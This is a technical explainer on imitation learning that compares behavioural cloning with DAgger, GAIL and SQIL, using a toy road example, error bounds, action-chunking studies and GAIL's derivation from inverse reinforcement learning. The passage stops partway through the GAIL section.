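# Imitation learning with environment rollouts: GAIL and SQIL compared with behavioural cloning

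## Learning from demonstrations, with and without acting

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to perform a task from records of an expert doing it. The expert can be a person, a slow planning program or a larger neural network. Engineers have used these methods in robotics, self-driving vehicles and video games, and more recently to train language models. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the aim as using a dataset of the expert's behaviour to approximate how it chooses actions. The simplest method uses only the dataset. Others also let the partly trained system act, and use the results to bring its behaviour closer to the expert's. Acting can reduce the amount of expert data needed, but it takes time, and outside a simulator it can do damage.

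People usually turn to imitation because a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and a reluctance to change lanes too often, and a programmer writing a scoring rule has to assign a weight to each. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence.

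### A car, a road and a shoulder

In a toy version of driving, a car travels along a road with a shoulder on its right. At each step, the car is in one of two *states*, on the road or on the shoulder, and the controller chooses one of three *actions*, steering left, straight or right. From the shoulder, steering left returns the car to the road at the next step, while steering straight keeps it on the shoulder. From the road, steering right puts the car on the shoulder. Steering straight keeps it on the road, except that one time in a hundred a gust or a rut pushes it onto the shoulder.

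A *transition* is one such move, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An *episode* is one run of a policy from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. A *demonstration* is a record of the states and actions in an expert's episode, and a *rollout* is the same kind of record for the learner's current policy. The expert in this example steers straight on the road and left on the shoulder.

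A *reward* is a score for a single step. Here it is 1 for every step on the road and 0 for every step on the shoulder. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. When a task has no fixed end, researchers keep the sum finite by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

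In imitation learning, the learner never sees the true reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the goal as a small gap J(π_E) − J(π), where J is the expected return under this reward, π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. They do not assume that the expert is optimal.

### Cloning from a data file

Behavioural cloning treats the problem as prediction: given the state, predict the expert's action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, write its usual loss as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

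$$\ell_{BC}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)\in D} -\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where D is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs and θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy. A pair adds about 0.01 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99, about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Minimising the sum is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and expert actions as labels. It needs a data file and a computer, and no car has to move.

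Suppose the file holds one drive of 50 steps. There is about a 61 per cent chance that the car never slipped, in which case the file contains only the pair "road, straight", repeated fifty times. Two policies could both steer straight on the road but differ on the shoulder, where one steers left and the other steers straight on. Both have a cloning loss of zero, because the loss has no term for the shoulder. Which one a neural network resembles after training depends on how it generalises from the road. When mistakes carry a learner into states like the shoulder, which are missing from its data, further mistakes become more likely and the total error can grow faster than the length of the episode, a problem called compounding error.

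The same difficulty arose on real roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) described a network that learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the view from an off-centre position, and the network had no examples of recovery. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. This worked because, as in few other tasks, both the shifted image and the correct response could be calculated from the geometry of the road.

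### The occupancy measure

The two policies on the toy road differ in where they take the car, and the occupancy measure records exactly that. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid \pi).$$

The sum adds the probabilities of being in state s at each time t, with later times discounted, and the factor in front divides that total among the actions. With γ = 0.99, the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so each entry is a percentage of discounted time.

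Let x be the total for the road and y the total for the shoulder, with the car starting on the road. Under the policy that steers back, the car reaches the shoulder only by slipping, so y = 0.99 × 0.01 × x, which is about 1. Under the policy that steers straight on, a car already on the shoulder also stays there, so y = 0.99 × (0.01x + y), which is nearly 50.

| State and action | Policy that steers back | Policy that steers straight on |
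|---|---|---|
| Road, straight | 99.0 | 50.3 |
| Shoulder, left | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shoulder, straight | 0 | 49.7 |

The expected discounted return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of ρ(s,a) times the pair's reward. With a reward of 1 on the road, the return is 99.0 for the first policy and 50.3 for the second, although the two policies are identical on every recorded state and therefore have the same cloning loss.

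The same sum explains why a learner can do well on a reward it never observes. If its occupancy measure equals the expert's, so does its expected return, for any reward that depends on states and actions. Ho and Ermon also use an earlier result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers π(a|s). The imitation problem can therefore be stated entirely as matching the expert's occupancy measure.

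Matching occupancy measures requires more information than cloning. Demonstrations give an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, but to estimate its own, the learner needs either the transition probabilities or rollouts. On the toy road, a handful of rollouts would show that the second policy differs from the expert, since it spends about half of its discounted time in a state absent from the recording. For tasks with a fixed horizon, theorists often use a separate measure for each step. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, define it as the probability that the policy is in a given state and takes a given action at step h.

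### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to improve a policy from rollouts when a reward is available. The learner acts, collects rewards, and makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. Since an action's benefit may come later, many algorithms estimate a value Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. On the toy road, steering left from the shoulder earns no reward at that step, but its value under the policy that steers back is about 98.0, compared with 97.0 for steering straight once before returning. The difference comes from spending one more step off the road. An algorithm can learn this by trying both actions, without a demonstration of a recovery. GAIL and SQIL apply reinforcement learning with a substitute for the missing reward. GAIL, or generative adversarial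 imitation learning, derives it from a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. SQIL, or soft Q imitation learning, assigns a reward of 1 to demonstrated transitions and 0 to the learner's own.

### Three kinds of access

Imitation methods differ in what the learner can use during training. Behavioural cloning uses only a fixed set of demonstrations. GAIL and SQIL also use the environment, where the learner can take an action and observe the next state. The learner is not given a transition model or a reward, and it cannot query the expert during training. Ho and Ermon (GAIL) and Reddy and colleagues (SQIL) both state these conditions explicitly.

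Rollouts take few resources in a video game but more on a robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or reset the scene. They add that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue.

A third group of methods adds *expert queries*: the learner reaches a state by its own actions, and the expert says what it would do there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard example, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Training begins with cloning on the expert's own episodes. The resulting policy then acts, the expert labels each state it visits with the correct action, and a new policy trains on the old and new pairs together. This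 cycle repeats, and at the end the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation. In early rounds the expert can control a fraction of the steps so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states, although Ross and colleagues found that handing over completely to the learner after the first round often worked best. On the toy road, the first slip onto the shoulder would produce the missing pair "shoulder, left". DAgger needs the expert to be available throughout training. This is easy when the expert is a planning program, as in one of the original tests, Super Mario Bros., but harder for a human, who has to keep naming the right action while the learner's decisions determine what happens next.

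Papers on imitation learning use "online" and "interaction" in different senses. Foster and colleagues use "online" for learning with expert queries. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use it for a learner that acts in the environment without expert queries, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise call methods online or offline according to whether training involves direct interaction with the environment. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning*, also use "online" for data that arrive in sequence while the learner updates its predictions. "Interaction" can also refer to the expert rather than the environment. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for consulting the expert, and Viano and colleagues define "on-policy interaction" as querying the expert along the learner's own trajectories.

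| What the learner can use | Examples | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Cloning | Offline |
| Demonstrations and the environment | GAIL, SQIL | Online for Garg and colleagues; inverse reinforcement learning for Viano and colleagues |
| Demonstrations, the environment and expert queries | DAgger | Online for Foster and colleagues; interactive for Viano and colleagues |

The confusion matters when someone applies a theorem from one setting to another. A proof that online imitation has no advantage over cloning may apply only to learners that query the expert, in which case it does not by itself show what GAIL or SQIL can gain from rollouts. The quickest way to identify the setting is to check whether the learner queries the expert during training.

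### From a driving network to SQIL

Histories of learning from demonstrations usually start with Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which describes a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University using a camera image and range-finder readings. A program generated the first training set, without any human driving, by drawing 1,200 artificial road scenes from many positions and angles. It labelled each scene with the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The trained network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train it on a human driver, but warned that examples of accurate driving alone would not teach it to recover from mistakes. By 1991, about five minutes of copying a driver was enough to train the network, and the van could travel at up to 20 miles per hour.

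A second line of work, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's goal by finding a reward that explains the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy for that reward. Zheng and colleagues trace the formal definition to Stuart Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, addressed the problem that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

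Abbeel and Ng's method imitates an expert without identifying the true reward. They described each state by a list of features, such as whether the car had just collided or was in the middle lane, and assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward. It adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. A policy that matches the expert's discounted feature totals gets nearly the expert's return, whichever weights are correct. Those totals are averages over the occupancy measure, so the method already matched occupancy measures, but only through the features the designer chose.

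Many inverse reinforcement learning methods solve a whole reinforcement learning problem in each round, and the computation required grows quickly with the size of the task. In 2016 Ho and Ermon showed that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. GAIL tries to match the occupancy measures directly, using a neural-network classifier in place of the hand-picked features of earlier methods. In 2019 Reddy and colleagues proposed SQIL, which keeps the rollouts but drops the classifier, and presented it as a proof of concept that constant rewards could be as effective as learned ones.

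## When behavioural cloning works and when its errors grow

The usual argument for letting a learner act during training is that a cloned policy's errors compound. In the oldest analysis, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Since 2024, theorists have shown that cloning often does much better than this but can do far worse in some continuous control problems.

### The quadratic bound

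Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy and the expert choose different actions at a step, averaged over the H steps of the expert's own episodes. An engineer can estimate ε from demonstrations held back from training. Now put the learner in control. Its episode matches the expert's until the first step at which the two would choose differently, and the probability that such a step occurs at all is at most Hε. From then on the learner may be in states that the demonstrations do not cover, and in the worst case it loses the reward of the whole episode. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, then

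$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le R\cdot H\varepsilon.$$

When the reward at each step can be up to 1, R equals H and the bound is H²ε. Foster and colleagues credit the argument to Ross and Bagnell, whose 2010 paper also gave three-state tasks in which the loss grows as H²ε.

On the toy road, leave out the gusts and suppose that a cloned policy steers right by mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. Suppose too that it steers straight on once it is on the shoulder, so that a mistake costs the reward for that step and every later one. The probability of no mistake up to and including step h is 0.999^h, and the expected loss is

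$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-0.999^{h}\right),$$

which is about 4.9 of 100 steps and 368 of 1,000. A horizon ten times as long multiplies the loss by 75. The factor is below 100 because a car can leave the road only once, and by step 1,000 about 63 per cent of cars have already left. If the policy steers back from the shoulder instead, each mistake costs one step, and the expected losses are about 0.1 and 1.

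The road is the same in both cases, and only the learner's behaviour on the shoulder differs. The road's recoverability parameter μ is the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Here μ is 1, but it would be close to H if the shoulder were a cliff. DAgger can learn to recover from mistakes, and its classical guarantee has μ in place of R, so when μ is small, the loss grows with H rather than H².

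### Whole episodes and the logarithmic loss

In the classical analysis, the error rate ε is at most of the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, where Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, n is the number of demonstrated episodes and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. This estimate does not fall as H rises, even though longer episodes contain more state-action pairs, because the pairs within an episode depend on one another. Foster and colleagues point out that the estimate cannot be improved in general, even with only two policies to choose from. Substituting it into the quadratic bound gives a loss of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n.

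Foster and colleagues found a way around the extra factor of H. Their argument applies to cloning with the negative log-likelihood, or logarithmic loss. Under a policy π, the probability of a whole episode is the product of the action probabilities π(a|s) and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms do not depend on π. The policy with the lowest cloning loss is therefore the one under which the recorded episodes, taken whole, are most probable. Seen this way, the data are n independent samples from a distribution over episodes, and a standard result on maximum likelihood gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

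$$D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi_E}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here P^π is the distribution over episodes that π produces. The squared Hellinger distance D_H² is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. The horizon does not appear on the right-hand side.

To get from this distance to reward, Foster and colleagues consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. The loss is at most R times this probability. It has the same value whether the expert or the learner is driving, because the two drives coincide up to the first disagreement, and so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no penalty. For an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state, the probability is also at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Together these steps give

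$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The result assumes that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy. Otherwise, the problem is *misspecified*. The guarantee is weaker for experts that choose at random among actions, which matters mainly for language models.

This is consistent with the 368 lost steps on the toy road, because that calculation kept the error rate at 0.001 as the horizon grew, whereas the new bound limits the chance of any mistake in an episode. At 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake. To keep that chance the same at 1,000 steps, the learner needs an error rate of about 0.0001. Its expected loss is then 48 steps, a little under 5 per cent of the episode, as it was at 100 steps. With the same number of demonstrated episodes, the learner has ten times as many state-action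 pairs from which to reach that lower rate.

The size of Π can bring the horizon back in. The toy road has two states and three actions, so there are nine deterministic policies that ignore the time, and log|Π| is about 2.2. If the learner may use a different policy at every step, there are 9^H of them, and over 1,000 steps the logarithm is about 2,200. Foster and colleagues summarise how their bound grows in each case:

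| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total bounded by a constant | Independent of H | H |
| Up to 1 per step | H | H² |

Most neural-network policies belong in the middle column, because they use the same weights throughout an episode. When a deterministic policy fits every recorded action, the choice of loss matters less, because counting errors gives a similar guarantee. If training doesn't achieve a perfect fit, the factor of H can return with a loss that counts errors, but not with the logarithmic loss.

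Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. In both tasks the expert was a trained network, and the learner had the same architecture with new random weights, so the problem was realizable. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at 1. The gap between learner and expert hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes supplied more data.

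In two other tasks, the gap to the expert grew somewhat with the length of the task. A small transformer that had to close a string of brackets in the right order fell further behind the expert as the strings became longer. The gap grew more mildly in a simple game of steering a car around obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the policy having to become more complicated as the task lengthens, so that log|Π| rises with H. They used the size of the expert network's weights as a rough measure of this complexity, and it rose steeply for the brackets and only a little for the car.

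### What expert queries can add

In the same paper, Foster and colleagues prove a limit on what expert queries can achieve. For any n and H, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every imitation algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n, even if it can query the expert and knows the transition probabilities. The bound holds even though μ is only 1 in this task.

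The same property holds in a variant of the toy road where each episode has a 1 in n chance of taking place on ice, and the expert's driving on dry roads doesn't indicate which way it steers on ice. Over n episodes, there is about a 37 per cent chance that no ice appears, whether the expert or the learner is driving. The expert can label only the states that the learner reaches, so if no ice appears, the learner has to guess how to steer on it, and it guesses wrong half the time. If the wrong action adds 1 to the loss at each of the H steps of an icy episode, the expected loss per episode is about 0.18 × H/n.

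Queries can still help with particular sets of policies. When each step has its own policy, queries replace R with μ in the guarantee. Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger only has to learn the correction, whereas cloning has to learn the first action. In another of their examples, a learner can identify the expert's policy in a few episodes by deliberately going to a state that the expert never visits. They call both examples somewhat contrived.

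The comparison also depends on the unit counted. Foster and colleagues count episodes, and an episode with queries contains H expert labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, obtains the expert's action there and updates the policy. After N labels, its loss is at most of order μH log|Π|/N. If one query uses as much of the labelling budget as C recorded state-action pairs, the budget for N queries covers CN/H demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is RH log|Π|/(CN). Queries therefore have the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 1,000 on a toy road of 1,000 steps. On the icy road, the advantage arises because N labels come from N different episodes instead of N/H, so the learner meets ice far more often.

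In four simulated robot tasks with a horizon of 1,000, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, although the gains were small on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang don't count the learner's own steps in the environment. Every label needs a new run, so a method that saves the expert's time may still take a lot of robot time.

### Continuous actions

The arguments above treat any difference between two actions as a mistake. But a steering angle is a real number, and a network trained on finite data will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore close to 1, so a bound that multiplies it by R is useless. The analysis needs to track how small differences develop instead.

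Suppose a car's distance from its intended line is multiplied by a factor a at each step, and an imperfect policy adds another millimetre of error each time. With a = 0.9, the system is stable, so old errors shrink and the car stays within a centimetre of the line. With a = 1.1, the system is unstable, and after 100 steps the car is about 138 metres off.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that cloning can be unsafe even in stable systems. They considered systems that are stable both without control and under the expert's control, with a smooth and deterministic expert. In some tasks of this kind, every smooth, deterministic learner has an error in operation that is exponentially larger in H than the best achievable error on the expert's data. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the learner's actions does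 not change the result.

Errors grow through feedback, because the learner's actions depend on states that its earlier actions have disturbed. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that copies the demonstrated actions well will destabilise at least one of the systems, and small errors then grow exponentially. The argument applies to every method that learns only from the expert's data, including inverse reinforcement learning if it never interacts with the environment. It assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. When the dynamics are known, some procedures avoid the problem, though they may be very slow to compute.

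In stable systems, exponential growth in error can also be avoided with a more complicated policy, such as one that commits to several actions at once or whose randomness varies strongly with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in unstable systems, no policy or algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case if the learner has only the expert's ordinary trajectories. Cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, when the expert stabilises the system and its demonstrations are spread widely enough over nearby states.

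These statements describe the hardest tasks in a class. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but cloning's errors did not grow in that way there over 500 steps.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A misspecified learner keeps some error however many demonstrations it receives. If that error is 0.001 per step, the calculation for the toy road applies as it stands, and a car that never steers back loses 368 of 1,000 steps even with unlimited data. Foster and colleagues give the general form for cloning that counts errors. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at a rate ε₀, the loss is at most of order

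$$RH\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon_0\right),$$

and this cannot be improved in general. With the logarithmic loss they can remove the factor of H, but only by measuring the mismatch over whole episodes, and a small mismatch at every step adds up over a long one. They leave a detailed study of misspecification and horizon to later work. A misspecified learner is also one that stands to gain from its own rollouts.

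Misspecification often arises because the expert has more information than the learner. Engineers may train an expert in a simulator using the exact position and speed of every joint, then train a second policy to copy it from camera images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *To Distill or Decide?*. They measure the learner's uncertainty at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the learner has observed. The unavoidable part of the gap between the expert and its copy is at most twice the sum of this uncertainty over all steps. If the most likely state has an average probability of 0.99, this bound reaches 1 after 50 steps, which is the largest possible gap because they scale the total reward to at most 1.

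Random motion makes the hidden state harder to infer. Song and colleagues added motor noise to simulated walking and running tasks and found that copying the expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning from images as the noise increased. In their theoretical model, copying works well when the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that more data cannot remove. They could sometimes improve the copied policy by training the expert with extra motor noise, which appears to make the expert's policy smoother and easier to predict. The experiments show that misspecification is a cause of failure, but they do not isolate the effect of the horizon, so the case that misspecification is the main reason for horizon dependence still rests largely on theory.

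### Action chunking and disturbed demonstrations

Action chunking is one of two common ways engineers limit compounding error without learner rollouts. The policy predicts the next several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback. The learner's imperfect reactions have no effect within a chunk, so deviations have time to die away. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity.

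Action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once, works only if the robot executes those actions. In Tool Hang, a difficult simulated manipulation task, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the number of predicted actions the robot executed. Executing slightly more of them raised the success rate sharply. Chunking suits the robot arm because the policy chooses target positions, and a separate fast controller moves the arm to them and damps out disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking made behavioural cloning perform much worse on it.

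For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands in some demonstration episodes, so that the system drifts off course and the expert has to correct it. On the toy road, this would add the missing pair "shoulder, left" to the data. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but with added noise the disturbance is real and no one has to calculate the correct response.

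The data file must contain the action the expert intended, without the noise. In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions failed badly at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved performance. The file should also include some undisturbed episodes, because noise shifts the expert's whole path and a learner trained only on shifted paths can miss the normal one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with an equal mixture of the two kinds of episode, a smooth system and an expert that keeps it stable, the squared deviation in operation is at most proportional to the horizon times the training error. On simulated robots the method performed about as well as DAgger, with all the data collected before training. It needs an expert who can work while the controls are disturbed, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots.

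### Competing explanations of chunking

Chunking is now standard in robot learning, but its success does not show that compounding error was the problem. Chunking may also help because human demonstrators pause and rely on memory. A policy that receives only the latest one or two camera frames cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, so it is misspecified for such demonstrators. Two groups examined these explanations in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

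Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a policy that chooses one action at every step from an observation several steps old. Such a delayed policy does not commit to a sequence or make fewer decisions. They also tried a version that picks a new random delay at each step. Their success rates in simulation, in per cent, include:

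| Task | Latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay recovers most of the benefit of chunking on the Libero tasks, partly because it can reproduce pauses. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrator stopped after reaching the handle, and a policy without a delay predicted the next action badly at that point. Across the Libero tasks, however, how much a delay improved prediction had little relation to how much chunking improved success, so pauses cannot be the whole explanation.

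Lazzati and colleagues add that an older observation comes from a time when the learner had drifted less. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that the worst-case error of an ordinary policy can grow as 2^H, whereas with chunks or delays of k steps it grows no faster than (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 2.6 × 10¹⁰. On this account, chunking reduces compounding error because it relies on old observations, not because it makes fewer decisions. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay closes only about half the gap, so the result there needs a further explanation. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many different delays and therefore behaves like an average of several models. The random-delay policy also uses all of these predictions, and its performance is close to that of chunking.

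Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasise memory more. They trained policies with two frames of context on four simulated tasks and varied the number of actions executed before each new observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted experts that used no longer memory than the learner, success was highest or nearly highest when the policy executed one action at a time. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the scripted expert in a furniture-assembly task, executing more actions between observations helped again.

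They also tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, which fits the explanation of Zhang and colleagues. With 200 or more demonstrations, adding data changed the best number of actions only slightly. In another test, a person marked where each of the learner's failed runs should have been interrupted, and the scripted expert supplied a correction from that point. Three rounds of this made no noticeable difference for the expert with pauses, and the learner still repeated alignment movements without finishing them. The corrections contained the same pauses, which were no easier to predict from two frames than before.

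Longer memory removed the need for action chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations of furniture assembly, policies with 12 to 20 frames of context succeeded in 93.2 per cent of trials while executing fewer than four actions at a time. The best policy with two frames of context succeeded in 90.6 per cent and executed six at a time. In two real-world tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, increasing the context from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions to execute at a time from eight to two and raised the success rate, though each setting had only 20 trials.

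Lazzati and colleagues, by contrast, report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly. The amount of data may account for much of the disagreement. They had 50 demonstrations for each Libero task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more and also designed a separate image encoder for older frames. Zeng and colleagues suggest limited data as a reason for Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang result too. They also note that the expert in that task succeeded in only about 70 per cent of attempts, and that discarding its failures may have made the remaining demonstrations appear to depend on the past.

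## How GAIL trains a learner against a classifier

Chunking, added noise and longer memory all improve a policy without letting it act during training. GAIL lets the policy act and trains it to match the expert's whole occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, and their derivation shows how a classifier can replace the missing reward.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

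Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They start from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the cost function c that solves

$$\max_{c}\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

Here E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of a policy. H(π) is its causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The minimisation inside the brackets is reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. The maximisation outside searches for a cost function that gives the expert a low expected cost and other policies a higher one.

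A neural network can represent almost any cost function, so with a finite recording it can fit accidents of the data. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a convex penalty ψ(c), or regulariser, from the objective. They prove that learning a cost in this way, and then running reinforcement learning on it, produces the policy

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi)+\psi^{*}(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}),\qquad \psi^{*}(x)=\max_{c}\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\psi(c).$$

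The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. It gives the largest difference in total cost between learner and expert that any cost function can produce, after subtracting the penalty. The two-stage procedure therefore matches occupancy measures, and the regulariser determines how their closeness is measured. The proof relies on expected cost being a sum over the occupancy measure. This makes the objective convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so swapping the maximisation and minimisation doesn't change the solution.

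With a constant ψ, the penalty has no effect, so even a small mismatch can produce an unlimited difference in cost, and the only solution is to match the expert exactly. This is an optimisation problem with one equality constraint, ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a), for each state-action pair. The learned costs are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints, and finding them is the dual of the matching problem. If the learner chooses "shoulder, straight" more often than the expert does, the cost of that pair rises, and if it chooses "shoulder, left" too rarely, that cost falls. Classic inverse reinforcement learning solves a complete reinforcement learning problem between adjustments of the costs.

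### Why exact matching fails on a finite recording

In practice the learner has only an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. In a large environment most entries of that estimate are zero, so exact matching would forbid every state-action pair missing from the recording. On the toy road, a 50-step drive without a slip gives an estimate of zero for every state-action pair on the shoulder. But a car that steers straight on the road slips once in a hundred steps, so even a learner that copies the expert perfectly on the road would end up on the shoulder and break the constraint. Another problem is that exact matching imposes one constraint for every state-action pair.

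Older methods avoided both difficulties by allowing only a few cost functions. Abbeel and Ng allowed only weighted sums of features, which corresponds to a regulariser that is zero for those sums and infinite for every other cost function. Such methods work with large neural-network policies, but if the car's speed were the only feature, a learner could match the expert's total for that feature while driving along the shoulder.

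### From a regulariser to a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows flexible costs and still tolerates small mismatches. They chose

$$\psi_{GA}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-c(s,a)-\log(1-e^{c(s,a)})\big]$$

for cost functions that are negative everywhere, and infinity for all others. The penalty on an expert pair is smallest when its cost is −0.69, the logarithm of one half, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches zero.

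Any negative cost can be written as log D, where D is a number between 0 and 1. The penalty on an expert pair is then −log D − log(1 − D). Substituting this into the formula for ψ* cancels the expert's log D terms and leaves

$$\psi_{GA}^{*}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_E\log(1-D)+\rho_\pi\log D\Big),$$

where ρ_E, ρ_π and D all refer to the pair (s,a). This is the objective of an ordinary classifier, and D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. The name for this classifier is the *discriminator*. In the original convention, used throughout this section, D is high for learner data and the cost is log D. Many later papers reverse it and let D be the probability that a pair came from the expert, which turns GAIL's reward of −log D into −log(1 − D).

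For each pair, the best value is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). Substituting it back gives, apart from a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$D_{JS}=D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+D_{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E),$$

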